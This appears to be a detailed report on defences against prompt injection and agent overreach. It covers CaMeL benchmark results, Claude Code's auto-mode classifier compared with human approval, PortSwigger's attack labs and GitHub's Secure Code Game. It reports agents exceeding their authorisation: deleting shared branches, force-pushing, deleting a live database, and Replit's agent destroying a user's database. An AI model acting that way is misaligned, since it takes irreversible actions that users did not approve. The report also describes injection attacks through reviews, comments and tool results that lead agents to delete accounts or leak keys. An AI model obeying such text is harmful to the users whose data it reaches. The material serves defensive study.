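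The original *AgentDojo* (2024) had 629 security tests, one for each pairing of a user task with an attack goal in the same setting. The version that Peters-Gill and colleagues describe has 949, because its workspace setting has 14 attack goals instead of 6.

In the revised version of the CaMeL paper, the agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Results vary greatly between models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published results for the older model GPT-4o as 53.6% of tasks completed and no successful attacks. In that paper's own run, undefended GPT-4o completed 83.0% of tasks, but 57.7% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

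According to Garby and colleagues, two injections counted as successful in the CaMeL paper's evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. The CaMeL paper treats this as outside what the design can prevent. The other was arguably not an attack, since the agent quoted a hotel review containing words that AgentDojo's check searches for.

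Other researchers later found a larger drop in completed tasks, especially with the policies on. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL that stopped all 629 attacks but completed fewer than a third of the tasks. The table gives results without attacks.

| Test of CaMeL | Model | Policies | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 runs (67%) |
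| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 runs (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 runs (71%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 runs (38%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all settings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 49 of 97 tasks (51%) |
| Ma and Schmid, adapted version | Not stated | Not stated | 29 of 97 tasks (30%) |

The banking figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks that the agent attempted three times each. Still, the policies seem to stop the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked 17 harmless tasks. Garby and colleagues also report a loss in a different system with similar policies, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without the policies and 8 after its developers switched them on.

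Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is weaker evidence of security than it seems. GPT-5.5 with no added defence also resisted all 949 attacks in a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got the same score with a much simpler method than CaMeL, in which a second model removes suspicious instructions from tool results. With this filter, GPT-4o completed 74% of the tasks. The filter outscores CaMeL, but it still relies on a model recognising an attack, as did the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also consider the benchmark's attacks too weak.

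CaMeL's main protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, which is the better reason to trust it. To estimate how much of AgentDojo this covers, Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking tests. In 97, the attack needed a tool call or a file that a program for the user's task would never include, so planning in advance should stop it. In the other 47, the program contained what the attacker needed. An agent that has to send money for its user can send it to the wrong account, so it also needs policies.

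### Simpler patterns for a small team

The design-patterns paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes six ways to build a more limited agent. They all follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Here is how each might work in the online shop:

| Pattern | Use in the shop | What injected text could still do |
|---|---|---|
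| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions, such as "show my last order", and never sees the results | Make it pick the wrong action from the set |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any orders or notes | Change the arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each delivery note and can answer only "damaged" or "not damaged", and code counts the answers | Falsify the answer for that one note |
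| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools reads the notes | Falsify the values that the plan uses |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify those values, unless a policy catches it |
| Context minimisation | The application turns the customer's message into a database query, then removes the message before the model writes a reply | Change the query, but not the reply directly |

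A small team could adopt the action-selector, map-reduce and context minimisation patterns with ordinary code. Map-reduce suits the employee who wants a summary of the day's complaints. A hostile delivery note could add one false complaint to the count, but the sender could have done that anyway by lying. The employee would lose some detail, because the summary could contain only the categories the developer had chosen.

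Plan-then-execute is also fairly easy to build, but the team has to check the arguments of any call that sends data or moves money. For example, a fixed plan to look up an order and issue a refund is not safe if text in the delivery note can set the refund amount.

CaMeL itself would take much more work to implement. The researchers' code is public, and Nikolaou and colleagues built their extension on it, but a team would still have to tag the output of every tool and write the policies. It would also have to document exactly what each tool returns, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it will never see. Bhagwatkar and colleagues call the implementation burden heavy.

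If an application does only a few jobs, its developers can get much of CaMeL's benefit without a privileged model. They can write the program for each job themselves and use a model only to read untrusted text, without giving it tools. Ordinary code can then check each value the model returns before using it. This doesn't work for an assistant that has to handle any request, which is what CaMeL was meant for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that such general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models.

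### Lost flexibility

An ordinary agent can change its plan after reading a tool result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths that the privileged model planned in advance. This limit caused most of the task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after the agent had read something. In other cases, the agent got data for the wrong period or machine and carried on because its program had no step to check for the mistake.

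CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with no policies enabled, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planning should shrink the loss further, but it can't help when the request itself, such as "do what this email asks", depends on untrusted text.

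Computer use is a harder test, because a program has to allow for many possible screens. Programs in the system that Foerster and colleagues built averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, even though its planner can't see the screen. Still, few users would accept so large a loss for everyday work.

Other designs let the agent plan one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which hides untrusted results from the planner and tracks their origin. The paper describes the resulting loss of utility as modest. SecureClaw gives the planner a reference number and a short summary in place of a sensitive document. When the agent tries to send an invoice, a policy engine approves that exact invoice and recipient, and a separate program sends only what was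 approved.

With GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and 4 of 629 attacks on it succeeded. An undefended agent completed 68 tasks. But SecureClaw's planner reads summaries of outside content, with text fields of up to 512 characters, so an injection could still influence the plan. SecureClaw relies on its policies to stop any harmful action that results.

Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several CaMeL agents and found that untrusted data lost its tags when one agent put it into a request to another. In their demonstration, text planted in a database of job applicants reached a messaging agent as part of its instructions, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. They fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, which lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The same leak is likely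 when a developer connects a CaMeL agent to an ordinary one.

### Writing the policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that people have to write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many approval requests may stop reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he finds such policies hard to think through.

Writing the policies may take little work for a narrow application. The refund assistant mainly needs the two checks Steve Wilson advises, on the customer's identity and the price paid. Similarly, one policy for AgentDojo's bank allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. Policies for a general assistant with dozens of tools are much harder to write, because whether to allow an action often depends on the situation. For example, a document may be safe to send to a colleague but not to a competitor.

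Several systems from 2026 try to reduce this work. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* has a model translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written company rules into Cedar, a formal policy language. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts policies from tool descriptions, examples of normal work and past attacks, and the system deploys them only after a formal check. Such a check can find policies that conflict or that break a stated requirement, but somebody who knows the business still has to review the result for requirements that nobody stated.

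CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a program before it runs. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depended at least partly on facts known only once the program runs, such as who can open a shared file. If a program breaks a policy, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model the reason, and the model can try to rewrite the program. CaMeLoT also allows rules about the order of steps, so the shop could require the agent to look up the price paid before issuing any refund.

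Garby and colleagues deal with over-strict policies differently. Their agent, Randori, lets the privileged model declare in its program that a particular piece of untrusted data may go into a sensitive call. The model must make this declaration before it reads any outside text, so an injection can't add an exception. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its policies on, twice CaMeL's rate.

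Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without exceptions, Randori blocked this attack but couldn't do the task, because the same exception allowed both. Checking where the data came from can't distinguish the real bill from the false one, since both come from the same file. A company could compare the payment with an order it had already placed, or have a person check it.

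## Claude Code, 2026: human approval compared with an automated check

OWASP, Meta and the CaMeL paper all call for human approval when an agent needs to do something risky. In 2026 Anthropic compared how often people and an automated check caught dangerous requests in Claude Code, its coding agent.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code can edit files, run shell commands and use the network, often on a developer's own computer. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it asks the developer to approve most of these actions before it takes them. Sessions normally started in this mode until August 2026. The software enforces the approval step whatever the model outputs, a protection that Lemkin's written instructions couldn't give him on Replit.

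Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so somebody who read every one would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts. Without an automated check, then, many users would realistically have had no check.

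### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run. Anthropic first offered it as a research preview, described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In current versions, it is the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

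Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system handles an action:

1. Fixed rules come first. A developer can write rules that always allow or always block particular commands, but auto mode sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without further review, since the developer can inspect the edits later through version control.
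3. Everything else goes to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, and this second verdict is final.
5. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

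The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. Probes like those in Anthropic's coding tests add a warning to the agent's context if a tool result looks like an injection. Withholding tool results from the classifier resembles CaMeL's split between two models, but the final decision in auto mode is made by a model rather than by ordinary code as in CaMeL.

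The classifier mainly judges whether the user authorised the action. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in Git). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The user can also set limits in conversation. If they write "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to a shared repository until they lift the ban. This is stronger than Lemkin's freeze, which only the agent could enforce. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the ban can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to fit the context window. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule.

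### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

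| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring both checks would therefore have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is hardly better than auto mode alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many requests. But testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, which could explain part of the drop. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

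With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. How well the figure applies to ordinary work is less certain. The testers may have been less careful than developers usually are, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

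Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the study. The 89% depends on which dangerous commands the testers saw, because a classifier does best on the kinds of danger its instructions describe. The figure covers only misses, so a useless check that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic measured false alarms separately, on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and found that an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls.

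### Real cases of overreach

The study used planted dangerous commands. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. They are useful for testing the classifier but poor for comparing it with people, because they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

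In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes) hasn't authorised a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server. Anthropic tried to fix such mistakes by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

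Anthropic also accepted more misses to reduce false alarms. The quick decision alone missed 6.6% of the real overreach but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second, slower decision cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, describes an outside test with a much worse result. The test used 128 scenarios based on four jobs, such as cleaning up branches and restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions (81%). The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier, so the fixed rules must have let them pass. The classifier reviewed the other 91 risky actions and missed 64.

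The test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another Claude model labelled the actions as risky or safe, with some human checking. The 81% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because a stricter view of what a vague request authorises would produce more "misses". But both results suggest the same weakness in judging what the user has consented to when the request isn't specific.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, which could explain part of the difference.

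### No successes in 720 attempts

Most of this evidence concerns mistakes that agents make without an attacker. Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests of attacks. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had also withheld some attacks from Anthropic, and the new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old version had missed.

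Trajectory Labs prepared 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not see beforehand, and tried each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario use the same injected text and task, so they will often have the same outcome. If every scenario either always worked or never did, repeating it would add no information, and the test would be equivalent to only 72 attempts.

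Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if repeats are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. With ten repeats of each scenario, the 720 attempts are equivalent to roughly 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between repeats (ρ) | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
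| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

We can't tell from the zeros which row is right, because every attempt had the same outcome. Testing three models doesn't solve this, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios. The last row is the cautious choice for a developer. Testing more scenarios would lower the limit in that row, but repeating the same ones would not.

Even then, the limit applies only to attacks like these, which Trajectory Labs had optimised against the older Claude Opus 4.7, not against the newer models or auto mode. A stronger attacker got past Opus 5 and its probes in the coding test described earlier.

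The test also shows little about how much auto mode helps, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. When Claude Code skipped all permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded across Anthropic's latest models. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each.

The automated check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made a clearer difference. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's Auto-review on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the browser through its own software, which left out the protections in the two companies' browser extensions.

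Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. The Trajectory Labs result is for Fable 5 and may not apply unchanged to the newer model.

### Willison's reservations

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands in the study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

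Willison was particularly worried about third-party software packages. An agent following a package's instructions for running its tests might fetch a second package that turns out to be malicious. Fetching packages is a normal part of programming, and he didn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against this. He would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

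Later that month Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that a security researcher had successfully attacked auto mode. He agreed with the researcher that an agent at risk of attack should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and without the developer's keys or passwords. A sandbox can complement an automated check by limiting what a command can reach if the check wrongly allows it.

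Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When to ask a person, and how often

These results are a strong argument against asking a person to approve every action. The person will miss most of the dangerous ones, and the company may believe it has a safeguard when it doesn't. Asking less often should help, but the testers did badly even early in their sessions, so developers also need to think about what they ask.

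People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may often reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. Users can judge a plan by what they want, which they know well, but to judge a shell command they have to work out its effects, often while thinking about something else.

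The classifier's errors suggest a similar division of work. It often recognises a dangerous action but misjudges whether the user agreed to it, which the user can confirm. A good approval prompt would describe the effect in plain words, such as "Delete 14 shared branches, including two that belong to colleagues?", and show the command as a secondary detail. Anthropic's study didn't compare wordings, so a developer who tries this should test whether it works.

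Narrow credentials and checks in ordinary code should come before any approval prompt, and routine actions that are easy to reverse can run without one. A person's approval is most useful for the few remaining actions that are hard to undo, affect other people or go beyond the original request. An automated check can review the rest, including actions that nobody anticipated.

Suppose the online shop handles 200 refund requests a day. An employee who had to approve all of them would probably soon start approving them without reading them. If only large refunds needed approval, as Steve Wilson's advice implies, the employee might see five a day. Each request should show the order, the amount paid, the proposed refund and the reason, so that the employee can check the refund.

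The study doesn't establish a safe number of prompts, but fifty is too many, since detection was already poor well before that. A company can measure its own detection rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong refund request, making sure that no money moves, and recording whether the employee refuses it. If employees approve most of these requests, the company should lower the maximum amount the assistant can refund, even with approval.

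## PortSwigger's labs: learning by attacking a web application

Developers can practise exploiting prompt injection and excessive agency in labs, exercises on small applications with deliberate flaws. PortSwigger, the British company that makes the web-testing software Burp Suite, offers such labs free in its Web Security Academy. When the Academy launched, Stuttard (2019) promised in *Introducing the Web Security Academy* that it would provide training in finding and exploiting bugs and in "defensive measures for avoiding them". In the labs on LLM attacks, learners only exploit the flaws, while the accompanying text covers the defensive measures.

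Four of these labs involve a website's support chat. A later group involves security scanners that use a language model. The learner always plays the attacker, and the victim is a user called Carlos.

### A chatbot that can run any database command

In PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting LLM APIs with excessive agency*, the learner attacks a website where a language model answers the live chat. The model can call a debugging function that takes a whole SQL statement and runs it on the site's database. The learner solves the lab by getting the model to delete the user Carlos.

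The mistake in this lab is easy to make. A tool that runs any command is convenient while a developer is testing a chatbot, because it saves writing a separate function for each kind of question. If the tool is left in place, it has all three of OWASP's root causes of excessive agency: it does far more than a support chat needs, its database login can delete users, and nothing checks a command before it runs.

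PortSwigger defines excessive agency more narrowly than OWASP does. *Web LLM attacks*, the text that accompanies the lab, applies the term to a model that can reach sensitive information through APIs and "can be persuaded to use those APIs unsafely". Nobody persuaded Replit's agent to delete Lemkin's database, so this definition would exclude that incident. A developer who learned the term here might protect a chatbot against hostile visitors but overlook the chatbot's own mistakes.

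### Flawed functions, reviews and chat windows

The chatbot in PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting vulnerabilities in LLM APIs* has three tools that look harmless, for password resets, newsletter subscriptions and product information. One of them puts its argument into an operating system command without checking it. The learner solves the lab by using this flaw to delete a file from Carlos's home directory. The flaw is an old one that doesn't depend on language models. The developer's mistake was to trust the model's argument, even though a visitor to the chat can largely control it.

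In PortSwigger's lab *Indirect prompt injection*, the learner can register an account and write product reviews. Another user, Carlos, often asks the chatbot about a particular leather jacket, and the model reads the jacket's reviews before it answers. The learner solves the lab by writing a review that gets the chatbot to delete Carlos's account during one of these conversations. The developer gave the chatbot access to both text written by strangers and a function that deletes the account of whoever is logged in.

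In PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs*, Carlos asks about the same jacket and the learner again has to get his account deleted, this time through an attack in his browser. The chat window treats the model's output as part of the web page, so any code in an answer can run with Carlos's login, an attack called cross-site scripting (XSS). The developer made the reviews display safely on the product pages, the obvious place for visitors' text, but overlooked the chat window, which the same text reaches through the model.

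### Scanners that log in as someone else

Security teams use scanners to look for flaws in their own web applications. Traditional scanners follow fixed rules, but PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* explains that an AI-powered scanner uses a model to read each page and choose what to test next. It can also log in, send requests and combine several actions. If the scanner reads a blog comment, the comment may change what it does next.

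The learner gets an ordinary account on a site with such a scanner, which reads comments and other text from users while logged in as Carlos. The goal differs from lab to lab:

- In PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting AI agents to perform destructive actions*, the scanner must delete Carlos.
- In PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting AI agents to exfiltrate sensitive information*, the learner must obtain and submit Carlos's API key, a secret that gives software access to his account.
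- In PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting AI agents to trigger secondary vulnerabilities*, the scanner must delete Carlos by way of a flaw on the internal network, which the scanner can reach and the learner can't.
- A fourth lab asks for sensitive information from a scanner that has defences of its own.

The labs share the design mistake of letting a program that is logged in as a real user read text that anyone can write. The system in the internal-network lab also makes the mistake of trusting every request from inside the network, including those from a manipulated scanner.

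PortSwigger compares these attacks to cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request under the visitor's login. Cross-site request forgery is a classic example of a confused deputy, which is the comparison the NCSC prefers for prompt injection in general. PortSwigger also notes that a scanner can leak data by posting it in a public form or feedback field. Blocking a scanner's access to other websites therefore won't prevent leaks if outsiders can read what it writes on the site it is testing.

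### How well the written advice fits the labs

For applications that use a language model, PortSwigger gives three pieces of defence advice:

- **Treat every function the model can call as public.** Anyone who can talk to the model can in effect call its functions. The application behind each function should therefore enforce access controls, such as requiring a login, and not expect the model to police itself.
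- **Keep sensitive data away from the model.** Developers should give it only data that their lowest-privileged user may see, and test regularly what it knows.
- **Don't rely on prompting to block attacks.** An attacker can usually get round an instruction such as "don't use these APIs".

Taken literally, the advice about data would stop the online shop's refund assistant from looking up any order, because a visitor who isn't logged in can't see orders. The advice makes most sense for training data, which the model might reveal to anyone. For data that the assistant looks up during a conversation, running the lookup with the rights of the customer who is asking is enough, provided nobody else's text is in the context.

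Treating functions as public would have prevented the mistake in the database lab, since few developers would knowingly publish a web page that runs any SQL command it receives. The same principle suggests fixing the flawed function by checking arguments from the model as strictly as text from a public form.

The advice works less well for the lab with the jacket reviews. The function that deletes accounts already refuses visitors who aren't logged in, but Carlos is logged in, so the request looks legitimate. The lab lacks a confirmation step outside the chat. PortSwigger recommends one in its explanation of how function calls work, but not in its defence advice. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but a request to confirm an account deletion would be much easier to judge, because somebody who has just asked about a jacket would probably notice it.

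None of the three pieces of advice covers the XSS lab, where the fix is to encode the model's output so that the browser displays any code as plain text.

PortSwigger separately advises giving scanners only the permissions the current test needs, using dedicated test accounts, enforcing access controls on the server, and treating all text that users can change as untrusted. A test account would solve much of the problem in the labs where the scanner deletes Carlos's account or leaks his key, because the attacker could reach only an account that nobody needs. It would not be enough on the internal network if the system there accepts requests based on where they come from.

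No lab asks the learner to apply any of this, and the platform doesn't test repairs. The learner completes a lab by deleting something or obtaining a secret. Even in the lab where the scanner has defences, the task is to get past them. PortSwigger describes the learning path for the support-chat labs as teaching "how to perform attacks", and 3 of its 17 steps are about defence. Other exercises, such as GitHub's Secure Code Game, do include a repair.

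### What a repair would involve

A learner who has solved the database lab knows that the debugging tool is dangerous but may not know what to do about it, and several plausible fixes would fail.

| Possible repair | Could a visitor still delete Carlos? |
|---|---|
| Tell the model never to delete users | Possibly, because nothing outside the model enforces the rule |
| Require a login before the chat opens | Yes, anyone with an account could do it |
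| Ask the user to confirm each command | Yes, because the user is the attacker |
| Give the tool a database login that can only read | No, but the visitor might still read other people's records |
| Replace the tool with narrow functions that check who is asking | No, and the visitor could read only their own records |

A confirmation step would protect Carlos in the lab with the jacket reviews, but it would be useless here because the attacker would be the one confirming. To choose between these repairs, a developer has to work out who controls the text and whose rights the tool uses, but the lab doesn't require the learner to do either.

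A platform could test the better repairs without involving the model, by sending a deletion command straight to the database under the tool's login and checking that the database rejects it. It would also need to check that the chat still answers an ordinary product question, since a learner could otherwise "repair" the application by removing the chat.

### The live model

The labs use a real language model, so its answers vary. PortSwigger says it has tested its solutions extensively but can't guarantee how the chat will respond, so learners may have to rephrase a message or change their approach slightly.

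This variation is realistic. A learner may see the model refuse a request and then carry out a very similar one a minute later. After seeing this, they are less likely to conclude from one failed attack that their own application is safe. A chatbot with scripted answers would be more predictable, but the learner might end up guessing which phrases the script accepts.

The drawback is that a learner whose attempt fails can't easily tell whether the idea was wrong or the model happened to refuse. If a correct approach works on 60% of runs, 16% of learners who try it twice will see it fail both times, and some will abandon it. On Immersive Labs, another training platform, UV reported in *AI Plugin Injection* that a prompt had taken 15 attempts to work and that the reason was unclear.

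A live model can also be unavailable. In *LLM labs not working*, Tien (2024) complained in September that the chat in PortSwigger's labs only ever showed that it was typing. PortSwigger passed the report to its team, but two days later another learner had the same problem. A single forum thread doesn't show how common such failures are.

Random variation would cause more trouble if a platform used the model to judge repairs. Suppose again that an attack works on 60% of runs. A platform that tried it once would accept a useless repair 40% of the time. Five independent tries would cut that to about 1% but would take longer and cost more. A direct test of the database's permissions doesn't have this problem.

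The scanner labs also collect data about learners. According to PortSwigger's *Academy Lab Telemetry Privacy Notice*, labs clearly marked for this purpose log learners' comments, the scanner's tool calls and the messages to and from the model. PortSwigger may use the logs to develop AI features, among other purposes. It tells learners to avoid entering personal data, and developers should avoid entering their employer's data too.

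### Attack practice for people who build

Attacking an application can teach developers things that are hard to learn from written advice. Many developers have read that a system prompt can't enforce a rule, yet they still write rules in system prompts. Someone who has got a chatbot to delete a user account has seen why relying on those rules is risky.

Developers also need some skill in attack to test their own work. Without it, they could easily overrate a defence. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that, in most cases, their designers had overrated.

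In PortSwigger's method for finding flaws, the tester lists everything that reaches the model, directly or indirectly, works out which data and functions the model can use, and then starts probing. A developer can do the first two steps on paper before the application exists. For the refund assistant, those steps would be enough to show that a delivery note could influence a payment.

Attack-only practice is limited because an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a developer has to close every way in that matters, within an existing codebase, and keep the application useful. A learner could solve all of these labs without restricting a database login or writing a function that checks who is calling it.

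Some of the skills the labs teach are also of little use to developers. In the scanner labs, success can depend heavily on how the learner words the injected text, which PortSwigger's accompanying material discusses at some length. Professional testers need that skill, but developers need it mainly for testing, because a good fix should work however the attacker words the text.

The labs can still serve their intended purpose. PortSwigger recommends the Academy to people who want to learn more about hacking or to become penetration testers (whom companies hire to attack their systems) or bug bounty hunters (who earn rewards for reporting flaws). The problem arises when a company uses the labs as its only training for developers and treats completed labs as evidence that those developers can build safely. Completion is weak evidence even of skill in attack, because PortSwigger publishes full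 solutions to the support-chat labs on the lab pages themselves.

A company can add practice in defence itself. After the database lab, a team could write down which functions a support chat needs, what each function should check and which tables the chat's database login may read. They could then build a small version and have a colleague try to delete a user through it.

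## GitHub's Secure Code Game: attacking an assistant and hardening it

GitHub, the website where many developers store and share code, offers a free game called the Secure Code Game that includes some practice in defence. Players get small programs with deliberate flaws and work on them in Codespaces, GitHub's online code editor, so they don't have to install anything. Joseph Katsioloudes of GitHub Security Lab created the game in 2023. It is open source, and anyone can propose new levels.

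The first season covered ordinary Python and C code. As GitHub (2023) explained at the launch, players repaired a flaw, checked that the program still worked, and then ran a set of prepared attacks against it. If the attacks failed, the player moved on to the next level.

Seasons 3 and 4 are about language models. In Season 3, released in 2025, players attack an LLM application and then repair it. Season 4, released in April 2026, is about an agent. GitPedia's *Secure code game*, which reproduces the project's README, lists their lengths as about 1.5 and 2 hours, compared with about six hours for each earlier season.

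GitHub says over 10,000 people have played the game. That figure covers all seasons, and GitHub was already using it when it launched Season 3, so it doesn't show how many people have tried the levels about language models.

Both seasons got their models from GitHub Models, which GitHub shut down on 30 July 2026 (GitHub, 2026). A company that wants to use the seasons for training should first check that the seasons have another source of models.

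### Season 3: attack, then repair

Each level of Season 3 begins with code and a system message, which contains the developer's instructions to the model. According to GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security*, the player first writes prompts that get the model to reveal a hidden secret, then changes the code and the system message so that those prompts stop working, without making the application less useful.

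This is closer to a developer's job than PortSwigger's labs are, because the player has to edit the application and keep it useful.

GitHub says each of the six levels focuses on a different defence and builds on the earlier ones. Its announcement lists four defences without matching them to levels. The README also mentions connected data sources, so part of the season probably covers text the application fetches from elsewhere.

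To see how the four defences work, suppose the online shop's developer has put a staff discount code in the support assistant's instructions, so that the assistant can recognise employees.

| Defence | What it does | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt wording | Sets the model's role, limits and output format | Tell the model never to reveal the code |
| Input filtering | Examines, changes or blocks the user's text before the model reads it | Block messages that ask for the code |
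| Output validation | Checks the model's reply against fixed rules | Withhold any reply that contains the code |
| LLM self-verification | Has a model check the reply | Ask a model whether the reply gives the code away |

### Which of these defences hold up

A carefully worded system prompt helps the assistant serve honest customers, but it is the weakest of the four defences. Nasr and colleagues got past such defences almost every time.

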